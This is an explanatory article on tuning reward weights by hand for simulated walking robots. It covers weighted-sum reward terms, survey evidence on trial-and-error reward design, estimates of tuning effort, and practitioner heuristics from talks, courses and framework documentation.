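# Tuning robot reward weights by hand while watching simulated rollouts

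## Robot rewards with many terms, and the loop for tuning them

In robotics, reward tuning means adjusting by hand the numbers that set how much a simulated robot gains or loses for each aspect of its motion. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers train many walking and object-handling controllers this way, usually in simulation first, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything.

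Published reward functions for walking robots add up roughly eight to twenty terms, such as how closely the robot follows a speed command and how hard its motors work. Engineers have no reliable way to calculate the right weight for each term beforehand, so they guess a set of weights, train a controller, watch it move, adjust the weights and train again until the motion is good enough. The final weights may still not accurately describe what the engineers wanted.

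### Learning to walk in simulation

The controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs joint commands many times a second. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up that later projects still build on. Its policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal runs 50 times a second. At each step the policy receives the body's velocity and tilt, the position and speed of every joint, its own previous output and 108 measurements of the ground around the robot. It returns a target angle for each joint, which a simple motor controller turns into torque.

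After each step a reward function gives the learning system one number, the reward. Training tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and counts later ones slightly less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Rudin and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%, so the return mostly reflects the next few seconds.

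Simulated robots practise in episodes, which here end after 20 seconds, or earlier if the robot's body hits the ground. A fall cuts off all the reward the robot would still have earned, so if the robot was earning a positive amount, falling lowers its total even when no reward term penalises it. The time limit is not a result of the robot's behaviour, so when an episode reaches 20 seconds, the learning algorithm adds its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

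Rudin and colleagues simulate 4,096 robots at once on one graphics card. They train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly runs the current policy for a while and then shifts it by a limited amount towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each robot takes 24 time steps between updates, and 1,500 updates take under 20 minutes, during which the robots gather about 34 days' worth of walking. They list training times of between 12 and 120 hours for earlier walking policies. At 20 minutes a run, an engineer can train a new policy just to see what a different set of reward weights does.

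### The weighted sum

Locomotion researchers nearly always write the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Each term $f_i$ is a formula that turns the robot's current state and action into a number, and its weight $w_i$ is a constant the designer picks. A term usually acts as a bonus if its weight is positive and as a penalty if its weight is negative. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) groups the terms into a task part, which rewards the robot for following velocity commands, and a style part, which discourages bouncing, tilting, large torques and abrupt changes of command. *SHOES* (2026), a paper on adapting trained legged robots to new hardware, describes a similar mix of velocity, posture and gait terms as "the standard quadruped recipe".

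The reward includes a style part because a speed command leaves most of the motion unspecified. Rudin and colleagues prescribed no gait, and their policies always settled on a trot, but often with a dragging leg or with the body oddly high or low. After tuning the weights, they had a policy that met all their constraints and worked on the physical robot.

### One robot's weights, term by term

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) list the reward weights they used to train seven robots. One table gives eight reward terms for three Unitree quadrupeds, the A1, Go1 and Go2, each with twelve motorised joints. They trained the robots in the simulation framework Isaac Lab, whose *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains the calculation for seven of the eight terms.

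Two terms reward the robot for doing the task. The first is *e*^(−error²/0.25), where the error is the difference between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity in m/s. It equals 1 for perfect tracking, 0.96 for an error of 0.1 m/s, 0.37 for 0.5 m/s and 0.02 for 1 m/s. The second term applies the same formula to the yaw rate, the speed at which the robot turns left or right.

Five terms are penalties. The squared vertical velocity measures bouncing. The sum of the squared roll and pitch rates measures how fast the body rocks from side to side and front to back. The torque and joint-acceleration terms sum the squared torques and squared angular accelerations of the twelve joints, and both grow quickly when the motion turns violent. The action-rate term squares the change in each of the policy's twelve outputs since the previous step, which penalizes jittery commands.

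The remaining term rewards long steps. When a foot lands, the program subtracts a threshold from the time the foot spent in the air, so a long step increases the reward and a short one decreases it. Rudin and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 seconds. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to a training framework for legged robots, uses 0.3 seconds and switches the term off when the speed command is close to zero.

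The table below gives the A1 weights. The last two columns show what each term would contribute in an ordinary trot.

| Term | Unit of the raw value | Weight | Example raw value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity tracking | none (0 to 1) | 1.5 | 0.96 | +1.44 |
| Yaw-rate tracking | none (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.96 | +0.72 |
| Vertical velocity | (m/s)² | −2.0 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
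| Roll and pitch rate | (rad/s)² | −0.05 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| Joint torque | (N·m)² | −0.0002 | 300 | −0.06 |
| Joint acceleration | (rad/s²)² | −0.00000025 | 120,000 | −0.03 |
| Action rate | none | −0.01 | 1.08 | −0.011 |
| Feet air time | s | 0.01 | −0.4 | −0.004 |

The example values are round figures for illustration, not measurements. They are based on tracking errors of 0.1 m/s and 0.1 rad/s, a vertical speed of 0.1 m/s, and roll and pitch rates of 0.5 rad/s. Every joint has a torque of 5 N·m and an acceleration of 100 rad/s², every policy output changes by 0.3, and two feet land after 0.3 seconds in the air, against a threshold of 0.5 seconds.

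The largest weight in the table is eight million times the smallest, mostly because the raw terms differ so much in size. A joint that swings back and forth a few times a second can reach accelerations of around 100 rad/s². Squared and summed over twelve joints, that comes to 120,000, while a tracking term can never exceed 1. With equal weights, the reward would be almost entirely joint acceleration. The weights also depend on the choice of unit. If the program measured angles in degrees, the squared acceleration would be about 3,300 times larger, and its weight would have to shrink by the same factor to leave the reward unchanged.

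Once the units cancel, the weights determine how much a change in one term counts against a change in another. With the A1 weights, doubling the torque in every joint from 5 to 10 N·m lowers the reward by 0.18, about as much as letting the velocity error grow from 0.10 to 0.21 m/s. On those two terms alone, a policy that halves its torques from 10 to 5 N·m by lagging another 0.1 m/s behind the commanded velocity gets about the same reward.

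Reward weights differ from robot to robot. Sabatini and colleagues give ANYmal, which has about four times the A1's mass, a torque weight of −0.00001, a twentieth of the A1's. A lighter robot needs smaller torques, and their squares are smaller still, so the torque term needs a larger multiplier to affect the reward noticeably. This reasoning gives an order of magnitude at best, and it may not even predict whether the weight should rise or fall. Rudin and colleagues report that they reduced the torque penalty when they moved their own reward from ANYmal to the A1.

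A large weight can be as misleading as a tiny one about how much a term affects the reward. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, trained Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot with weights from −120 on body posture to −0.000001 on joint acceleration. The −120 multiplies a squared error in radians and metres, so an error of 0.05 squares to 0.0025 and subtracts only 0.3 from a reward that gives up to 7 for velocity tracking.

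Rewards for humanoids have more terms. Sabatini and colleagues list 13 weights for the Unitree H1 and 18 for the G1, including −200 for falling and separate penalties for hips, arms and torso that stray from their default pose.

Many frameworks, like the environment that Zhu and colleagues use, also multiply every weight by the length of a time step. According to *Rewards*, a documentation page for the simulation framework mjlab, this scaling gives a task the same episode total at 50 steps a second as at 200. Weights then act as rates per second, so the trot in the table earns about 2.0 a second, or about 40 over a full 20-second episode.

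### One turn of the loop

Each round of tuning starts in a configuration file. In LeggedGym-Ex, for instance, the designer lists the reward terms by name, with a weight beside each, and starts a training run. The framework looks up the matching formulas, drops any term whose weight is zero, and adds up the rest at every step.

During the run, the framework logs each term's contribution separately. mjlab divides each term's total by the episode's duration, so a robot that fell after three seconds can be compared with one that lasted twenty. The tuner can see from the curves for each term whether velocity tracking is still improving and how much each penalty takes away from the reward. The tuner can also plot task metrics whose definitions don't involve the weights, such as the velocity error in metres per second.

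Then the tuner watches rollouts, usually as video from the simulator. Suppose the robot keeps to its commanded speed but barely lifts its feet. The air-time curve is slightly below zero because every step is shorter than the threshold, but at a weight of 0.01 the penalty is too small to matter. The tuner might raise that weight to 0.1, train a new policy and watch again. The new policy may take longer steps, but it may also use more torque or rock more, because all the terms act on the same motion and changing one weight can alter the effect of the others.

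*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes one pass through the tuning loop, with a software agent doing the tuner's job. The agent raised the tracking weights from 5.0 and 2.5 to 7.0 and 3.5, trained for 2,000 iterations, and got a velocity error of 0.27. Velocity error is a better basis for comparison than total reward here, because raising the tracking weights increases the total even if the robot moves exactly as before.

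### The reward design problem

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the loop in four steps: propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour, revise the reward. The paper also gives a formula for what the loop is trying to solve, the reward design problem, and traces the idea to work by Satinder Singh and colleagues in 2009:

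$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward function, and $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the training procedure that takes $R$ and returns a policy trained in the simulated environment $M$. $F$ scores how well that policy does what the designer wants, and is unrelated to the terms $f_i$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance, since two training runs with the same reward can produce different policies. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration, and $R^*$ is a reward from that set with the highest average score.

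Training maximises the return under the reward $R$, but the designer cares about the task metric $F$. For a robot arm that has to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, $R$ might reward reaching, lifting and holding, and $F$ might be the share of trials in which the hold succeeds.

People tuning by hand mostly keep the terms fixed and search only over the weights, eight of them for the A1. Each evaluation of $F$ takes a full training run, so trying every combination of three values per weight would take 6,561 runs, or 91 days at 20 minutes each. The formula also doesn't indicate which weight to change next, so the tuner decides by judgement.

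$F$ is largely judgement too. A tuner can measure the velocity error and count the falls, but someone usually judges whether a gait looks steady, or gentle enough for real motors, by watching video of a handful of rollouts. Hardly anyone writes that part of $F$ down as a function.

Although $F$ is what the designer cares about, it can't serve directly as the training reward if a person has to judge it by eye. Training needs a reward at every step of every robot, about 147 million rewards in the 20-minute run of Rudin and colleagues. If a program can detect success, it can give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but an untrained policy rarely succeeds because it moves the joints more or less at random. An arm that flails over a table will almost never pick up a cube and hold it for two seconds, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the algorithm can't tell a better attempt from a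 worse one.

A reward based only on success also leaves out how the robot moves, so a walking robot that arrives dragging a leg gets the same reward as one that arrives at a clean trot.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats this as a trade-off. Binary completion flags can match the designer's intent closely but be too sparse to learn from efficiently, while rewards that are easy to optimise may match it poorly. For example, a term that rewards moving the gripper closer to the cube gives the algorithm feedback from the start of training, but it also rewards an arm that reaches for the cube and never lifts it.

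## How common hand-tuning is and how long it takes

There is reasonable evidence that hand-tuning is common, but very little on how much time it takes. Some researchers jokingly call the tuning loop "graduate student descent", as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions in a footnote. The name is a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, with a student making the adjustments instead of a program that changes the network's parameters in whatever direction reduces the error.

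### Who tunes by trial and error

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent one. The respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and at two US research universities.

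Because of that screening, the 92% is a share of reward designers. The share among all reinforcement learning researchers is probably much lower, because many of them never write a reward. Roy (2024) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward already written.

Twelve of the 24 respondents said their latest reward was for a robotics task. Only two respondents had not used trial and error, so at least ten of the twelve roboticists had. The questionnaire had no question about the type of robot, so some or all of them may have been training arms or wheeled vehicles. The trial-and-error question was yes-or-no, so someone who changed one weight once would give the same answer as someone who spent a month retraining or someone who rewrote the reward terms and left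 the weights alone.

The other answers match how robot engineers tune rewards. Eighteen people judged a reward by watching the trained behaviour, 15 plotted a performance metric and six plotted the return. Thirteen had changed a reward because performance levelled off too low, and seven because they saw the learning system exploiting a loophole. Fifteen had started from a reward that somebody else had written.

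In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, chose ten for close study and corresponded with the researchers who wrote them. The researchers behind eight of the papers explained how they had designed the reward. All eight teams had started with a weighted sum, then tuned the weights or changed the terms by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them.

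Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues learned the missing details through correspondence.

All eight papers used hand-tuned rewards, but eight is a small sample. If a quarter of the papers in the field had used some other method, all eight papers in a sample would still have used hand-tuning about one time in ten. Booth and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the driving study, cite the result as covering every surveyed publication, but it covers only eight of the 19.

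Neither sample is direct evidence about legged robots. The main reason to expect the same there is that walking rewards are also weighted sums. Knox and colleagues also suspect, from informal conversations with other researchers, that trial and error is widespread in many other domains.

Robotics papers often state as fact that hand-tuning is common and slow, but they give little evidence. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, call per-task reward tuning in robotics "slow, brittle, and dominated by trial-and-error" and cite Booth and colleagues. That citation rests on the 24-person survey and a study of 30 experts working on a toy problem, so it adds no new evidence about robots. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), which trains a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up, says more cautiously that there "may have been" a lot of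 trial and error behind the field's best-known walking results, and that papers often don't describe it.

### What robot papers report about effort

Tuning effort has three parts: the machine time for one training run, the number of runs, and the time a person spends inspecting each result and deciding what to change. Robot papers usually report the machine time, sometimes the number of runs, and hardly ever the human time.

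Ordinary walking policies no longer take the 12 to 120 hours to train that Rudin and colleagues listed in 2021. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues train two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The simulated robots learn on rough terrain with random pushes and randomised physics, which usually make training slower.

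In *Quadruped Robot Simulation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a four-legged robot took about seven hours to train on a single desktop machine, 28 times as long as Seo and colleagues' humanoids. The two projects used different simulators and algorithms, so the gap is weak evidence of which robot is harder to train, but it shows how much the time for one round of tuning still varies.

Hardly any papers report how many training runs a hand-tuned reward took, but automated searches give some idea of scale. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model writes and revises the reward, and each search trains 24 to 40 policies. The researchers fixed that budget beforehand, so it doesn't show how many runs a person would need. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* numbers its experiments on one quadruped up to 71, but an AI agent ran them, and some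 changed things other than the reward.

Someone who starts from good weights may need far less tuning. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trains policies for a large set of computer-generated robots, and one list of weights worked for all of them. For the final experiments, the researchers changed four weights for the humanoids to improve the style of their gait. Two features of the reward probably helped. It averages the joint and foot penalties over the number of joints and feet a robot has, and it raises every penalty's weight gradually from zero during training, which, according to the paper, makes the exact values matter less. The paper's table of weights doesn't show how many runs it took to find the shared list.

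*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) also found that a wide range of reward weights worked, in simulations of a human arm. In a task where the arm has to choose the correct response to a cue, any success bonus between 0.5 and 100 gave 100% accuracy, as long as the reward had no term for physical effort. Weights on the distance to the target could vary a thousandfold with hardly any effect. With an effort term, the balance between weights mattered more, and too large an effort weight made the arm fail the task. According to the paper, a designer who follows its guidelines might still need a few rounds of adjustment. Rewards for walking robots nearly always include effort penalties, usually several, so the results with an effort term are the closer comparison.

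*E-SDS* (Yalcin, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few stated figures for human time. It reports that its system cuts the human effort of designing a humanoid's reward from days to less than two hours. A vision-language model writes two candidate rewards from a demonstration video and terrain measurements. The system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the better reward. Three rounds take about 99 minutes, or 16 to 17 minutes per policy.

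Yalcin and colleagues assert the "days" figure in that comparison, but they didn't time anyone tuning a reward by hand. The hand-written reward they compare against consists of 13 terms from earlier literature. The 99 minutes is the running time of an automated process, while the days are human labour. The 99 minutes also covers only one of four terrains and excludes the manual work of writing the model's prompts, which they list as a limitation.

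Papers on reward tuning could report human labour separately from computing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on teaching robot arms from a mixture of real and simulated practice, does this for a drawer-opening task, though none of the work it reports was reward tuning. Building the simulator took about one working day and recording 200 demonstrations by hand took about two, while the 9.4 hours of reinforcement learning ran unattended. Papers that automate reward tuning tend to count only the computing. For example, *ROOT* (2026), a reward-search method that its developers tested on a cantering quadruped, reports GPU-hours and requests to AI models.

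Two recent studies look at the burden on people, but in much simpler settings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested whether a new alignment metric reduced the time 11 practitioners spent choosing between ready-made rewards for a small grid-based game. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) examined how mentally demanding practitioners found it to tune weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Results from a game with a clear landing target may not carry over to someone judging whether a robot's trot looks steady.

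### A worked estimate

With so few measurements, a rough calculation is the best way to see which of the three parts matters most. If a tuner makes *N* training runs, each takes *m* minutes of machine time, and the tuner spends *h* minutes on each result, then

$$\text{machine time} = N m, \qquad \text{hands-on time} = N h.$$

This estimate assumes 40 runs, the upper end of the automated searches, and 15 minutes of hands-on time per run. The 15 minutes is a guess that allows enough time to watch ten 20-second rollouts (just over three minutes), read the curves for eight or ten terms, decide on a change and edit the configuration file. The runs happen one after another on one machine in eight-hour working days, except for the seven-hour runs, which happen twice a day, once during working hours and once overnight.

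| Length of one run | Runs | Machine time | Hands-on time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 40 | 280 hours | 10 hours | 20 |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 13 hours | 10 hours | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 33 hours | 25 hours | 7 |

Cutting each training run from seven hours to 20 minutes shortens the project from four weeks to three days, but the hands-on time stays at ten hours. If the tuner uses the faster runs to try 100 settings, the project still finishes much sooner than with slow training, but the tuner does two and a half times as much work.

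The total depends heavily on the guessed attention time per run. At five minutes of attention per run, 40 runs need a little over three hours, and at an hour per run they need a full working week. The table also leaves out waiting. The tuner can do something else during a seven-hour run, but 20 minutes may be too short to get into other work. A tuner who just waits spends about 23 hours on the 40 short runs.

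Because chance affects each run, a careful tuner trains each setting more than once. With three runs per setting, the 40 settings take 40 hours of computing, and inspection takes longer if the tuner watches every run.

### Whether faster training has saved human time

Fast training makes it practical to search many settings automatically. Seo and colleagues keep their humanoid reward to fewer than ten terms, compared with the 20 or more they describe as traditional, partly so that they can sweep through settings quickly. In a sweep, a program trains many policies and ranks them by a task metric such as velocity error. At 15 minutes each, a tuner who ran 100 settings and watched only the best ten policies would spend two and a half hours watching, compared with 25 hours for all 100. But velocity error doesn't measure how the gait looks, so the top ten could leave out a smoother policy that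 tracks slightly worse.

However, Seo and colleagues write that these cycles "remain expensive in practice", especially for humanoids. Training a policy that will work on a real robot means adding varied terrain, random disturbances and randomised physics, which they say pushes humanoid training back up to several hours. Their recipe is meant to solve this problem. They also describe a longer loop around the simulated one, in which engineers put the policy on the robot, find a mismatch, correct the simulation and retrain. A faster graphics card doesn't shorten the hardware testing in that loop. Their 15-minute recipe also took careful tuning of the learning algorithm, so some of the human effort may have moved from the reward to other settings.

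Existing methods that generate reward functions with language models still need "substantial manual tuning" to perform reliably on complex robot tasks, according to *MAPL* (2026), a paper on learning walking rewards from a language model's preferences.

Most of these statements come from researchers proposing their own methods. *MAPL*, *E-SDS*, *Constraints as Rewards* and the work by Lee and colleagues all present alternatives to hand-tuning, which gives the researchers a reason to describe it as slow. Seo and colleagues have a reason to stress how much a faster recipe helps. None of them timed an engineer at work, before or after training became fast. The drop in waiting time per run is well documented, but the published figures don't show whether the total hours people spend tuning have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

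## What practitioners say they do

Papers usually report only the final weights, so most descriptions of the tuning come from talks, blog posts, course handouts and software documentation. These sources describe roughly the same order of work. The tuner copies a reward that already works on a similar robot, gets the new robot to do the task, adds or raises penalties until the motion looks right, and then trains for much longer than seems necessary from the reward curve.

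First-person accounts are good evidence of what people do and which faults they run into. They are weaker evidence that a habit works, because a tuner rarely trains the same robot again without it. Someone who always trains for 30,000 iterations can't tell whether 10,000 would have been enough. Talks also overrepresent successes, because most people who give them got their robots to walk.

One of the most detailed accounts is a webinar that Kyle Morgenstein, a doctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, gave for the robotics company Humanoid. He calls reward tuning "very much an art and not a science" and warns that others may approach it quite differently.

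### Starting from copied weights

According to the documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, the fastest way to add a robot to the framework is to copy an existing one and modify it. The documentation suggests starting from the Go2 for quadrupeds and the G1 for two-legged robots. Tuning the rewards is the last of the six steps it lists.

Morgenstein has a set of rewards that he likes and uses everywhere, and he says he didn't derive it from first principles. Menlo's *Reward Design*, which documents the reward for the legs of a humanoid called Asimov, credits much of its reward list to open-source humanoid projects.

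Some published weights also seem to have been copied. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a quadruped paper not to be confused with the similarly titled one by Sabatini and colleagues, uses exactly the A1's penalty weights for vertical velocity, roll and pitch rate, torque, joint acceleration and action rate. Two teams tuning independently would be very unlikely to both arrive at 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. *Parameter Tuning Guide*, written for the G1, uses the same joint acceleration weight, although the G1 is a humanoid with 29 joints and the A1 a quadruped with twelve. Either that weight can vary widely without much effect, or at least one of these robots uses a value that nobody chose for it.

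### The task first, then the penalties

NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a list of rules of thumb from the company's robot-learning team, divides a reward into task, style and regularization terms. The team starts with the task term and gives it the highest weight. It adds style terms, such as keeping the torso upright, when the robot's behaviour looks ugly. Once the robot can learn the task, the team adds regularization terms, such as penalties on torque and abrupt commands. *Tutorial 6*, on Menlo's forum, gives nearly the same order for walking, starting with velocity tracking and upright posture, then foot lifting and contact, then smoothness and safety.

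University courses teach this order too. In Stanford CS123's *Lab 4*, students train a small quadruped called Pupper on velocity tracking alone, which takes about 20 minutes. They then add a term for saving effort and retrain, and after that they can tune whatever they like. A project in NYU Tandon's *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control for Autonomous Systems I* starts from a Go2 policy already trained on velocity tracking alone. The robot's feet slip, its contacts are unstable, and the policy wouldn't work on the physical robot. Students improve it by adding terms for posture, foot clearance, slipping, smoothness and collisions.

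The Stanford handout also recommends making the weight on tracking linear velocity about double the weight on tracking turning. The A1 weights and the lists from Menlo and *Parameter Tuning Guide* have that ratio, but Sabatini and colleagues reverse it for the G1, with a weight of 2.0 on turning and 1.0 on linear velocity.

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, give reasons for their penalties, which most papers leave out. They trained a Unitree Go1 with 19 reward terms and describe several as responses to faults in earlier attempts. In some runs a joint hit the end of its range for a single time step, so they set a penalty of −100 on reaching a position limit. The robot's calves scraped the ground when it walked backwards, so they added penalties for calf and thigh contact. They also weighted smooth commands and staying near the default joint angles more heavily than other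 projects do, because this improved performance at high speed.

The accounts differ on what it means to add penalties later. Stanford's students add them in a later training run that starts again from an untrained policy. Zhu and colleagues add them within one run, raising the regularization weights steadily from zero over the first 10,000 training steps. NVIDIA also recommends phasing these penalties in gradually during training. Morgenstein describes using large task weights and small penalty weights, and expects training to optimize the largest terms first.

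In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019), Xie, Clary and colleagues were already looking for another way to train Cassie, a two-legged robot about a metre tall. They considered repeated redesign "inevitable in practice", but warned that adding terms one at a time makes a reward ever more cumbersome and can change the behaviour unexpectedly. They also found that an old policy often lost features of its gait that they wanted to keep when they continued training it on a new reward.

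One group recorded what an old policy did in a sample of situations, then trained a new policy from scratch on a rewritten reward, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The new reward only had to describe the desired change, such as smoother movement or higher steps. The designer still has to choose a weight that sets how closely the new policy must follow the old one.

### Why large weights might come first

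Morgenstein says that a weight "loosely encodes the order" in which the policy learns its skills. His explanation involves the critic, a second neural network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. After every step the algorithm compares the outcome with that prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step and $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction for state $s$. The temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is positive when the step went better than predicted. PPO uses these errors to determine which actions to make more likely.

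Terms that change the reward a lot produce large errors in the critic's predictions, so they have the most influence early in training. With the A1 weights, a robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s earns about 0.03 a step for velocity tracking, and a robot within 0.1 m/s of the command earns 1.44. Halving every joint torque from 5 to 2.5 N·m adds 0.045, about a thirtieth of that difference. Once the robot tracks well and the critic has learned to predict the tracking reward, most of the remaining error comes from the small penalties, so further training smooths the motion.

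The arithmetic supports the first half of this explanation. The second half is conjecture, because Morgenstein presents it as intuition from robots he has trained and shows no runs that compare learning order under different weights. He also says that training aims to minimise the temporal-difference error, which is true of the critic but not of the policy. PPO trains the policy to raise the return, so the policy can still learn from an action that does better than predicted, even when the critic's prediction is accurate.

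A large weight also can't make a robot learn a hard skill first. Morgenstein describes how a colleague trained Spot to run at more than 5 m/s. The factory controller reached 1.25 m/s. Asking for 5 m/s from the start gave the untrained robot almost no reward signal. With the A1's tracking formula, a motionless robot would earn *e*^(−100) of the maximum, effectively zero, and one shuffling forward at 0.1 m/s would earn too little more for training to detect. No practical weight fixes that. The colleague started with commands of up to 1 m/s and raised the limit as the robot improved.

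Morgenstein also recommends choosing terms that the tuner can adjust independently, such as foot height and walking speed. A robot can walk at 1 m/s whether it lifts its feet 10 or 15 centimetres, so a tuner can set the two separately even though the physics of the body links them. Penalties on torque and joint acceleration would be harder to adjust independently, because a joint usually needs torque to accelerate.

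The formula inside a reward term can matter as much as its weight. Most tracking terms square the error before taking the exponential, which produces a bell curve that is almost flat near zero error. Without the square, the curve has a sharp peak. If a robot is 0.05 m/s off its commanded speed and the scale is 0.5 m/s, removing the error adds 0.01 to the squared term and 0.095 to the unsquared one, almost ten times as much.

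Morgenstein uses the sharp version for secondary goals, such as holding the body at a set height. He avoids using it for every term, because the policy then never settles and the robot jitters. He says choosing between the two versions is mostly trial and error, and the choice can drastically change how smooth the policy is. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use the unsquared error for both their main tracking terms, and their robot walked on gravel and sand.

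### Bonuses for staying up and penalties for falling

Morgenstein's firmest rule is to keep the total reward positive. If a robot loses reward at every step, it can lose less by falling and ending the episode early, and training tends to produce that behavior. He prefers an alive bonus, a small reward for every step without a fall, because he finds a penalty for falling harder to reason about and tune.

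Elle Miller (2026) writes in *The art of robot reinforcement learning* that she used to subtract 10 from the reward whenever a robot hand dropped the ball it was learning to bounce or rotate. She then realised that this can slow learning, so she now ends the episode and relies on the loss of future reward as the penalty.

Other projects do penalise falling. LeggedGym-Ex gives −1 to −10 as the typical range, and Sabatini and colleagues use −200 for the G1. In a framework that multiplies weights by a time step of 0.02 seconds, −200 becomes a single deduction of 4, whereas the G1 can receive up to 3 a second for perfect tracking. NVIDIA treats a larger fall penalty as a quick fix that needs separate tuning for each task. It prefers to credit the robot, when it falls, with the critic's prediction of its future reward, so that the robot neither gains nor loses by falling.

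By default, LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* counts any negative total reward as zero. This removes the incentive to fall early, but it prevents the learning algorithm from distinguishing a step with a total of −0.1 from one with −3.

Morgenstein suspects that large fall penalties cause what he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome", in which many humanoids take small stutter steps to keep their balance. Falling usually carries the largest penalty in their training, so the robot may learn to prioritize staying upright above everything else. But later in the same talk he attributes the difference between these robots and ones that move smoothly to how accurately the engineers measured the physical robot for the simulation. An alive bonus also discourages falling, so replacing the fall penalty with one may not remove the stutter.

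### Training past the plateau

Morgenstein trains for two to five times longer than the reward curve suggests. The curve flattens once the robot has learned the task, because the task terms supply most of the reward. At that point the robot walks, but "it might look a little ugly doing it". He attributes the later improvement in smoothness to the small penalties, which barely change the total reward. He usually trains for 20,000 to 30,000 iterations with about 4,000 simulated robots before trying a policy on hardware.

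NVIDIA reports that 15,000 iterations of Spot training with 4,096 robots took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, Morgenstein's runs would take between five and eight hours, far longer than the 15 or 20 minutes the fastest recipes need. Stanford's students also move from short runs to a long one. The final policy uses at least 300 million time steps, although one policy took a billion, according to the handout.

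If Morgenstein is right, a policy that has trained for 20 minutes will still get much smoother with more training, so short runs may mislead a tuner. The tuner might see jitter and raise a penalty when the policy only needed more training, and the higher penalty might then make the robot sluggish in the final run. Logging each reward term separately helps, because a penalty that is still shrinking after the total reward has levelled off is a sign that training isn't finished.

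A robot can work without long training. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained for 5,000 iterations, or about three hours, and their Go1 stayed on its feet through three progressively harder kicks. They had set unusually high reward weights on smooth commands, which may have achieved some of what Morgenstein relies on longer training to do. Neither account includes a run that changed only the length of training.

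### The spread of the policy's actions

Morgenstein watches the standard deviation of the policy's actions more closely than any other curve, including the reward and the success rate. During training, the policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation for its actions, and the algorithm draws each action at random from that distribution so that the robot tries different things. On the finished robot, the controller uses only the mean. The standard deviation usually starts at 1 and should settle at a smaller value above zero. If it doesn't, he says, nothing else the tuner does matters, because the policy has not learned what its actions do.

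When the spread grows, he mainly suspects the joint controller, which pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. For example, a joint might exert at most 25 N·m, with a policy output of 1.0 moving its target by 0.25 radians. At a spring stiffness of 20 N·m per radian, an output of 1.0 produces 5 N·m. The joint reaches its limit only at an output of 5, which random outputs with a standard deviation of 1 almost never reach. At a stiffness of 200, it reaches its limit at an output of 0.5, and about 62% of random outputs go beyond that. Outputs of 0.6 and 2.0 then have the same effect, so the algorithm learns little from the difference.

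Joint stiffness can make a robot's motion jerky, and a tuner who doesn't realize this might spend days adjusting the smoothness penalty. Morgenstein sets the stiffness so that a joint uses its maximum torque only when its target is a full range of motion away, and sets the damping to about a twentieth of the stiffness. He calls both heuristics that work for him.

NVIDIA also expects the spread to shrink, but suspects a different cause when it doesn't. PPO usually includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards randomness to keep the robot exploring. When the task reward is noisy or contradictory, the updates from different robots largely cancel out, and the small but steady push from the entropy bonus outweighs them. The team prefers to fix this by improving the reward.

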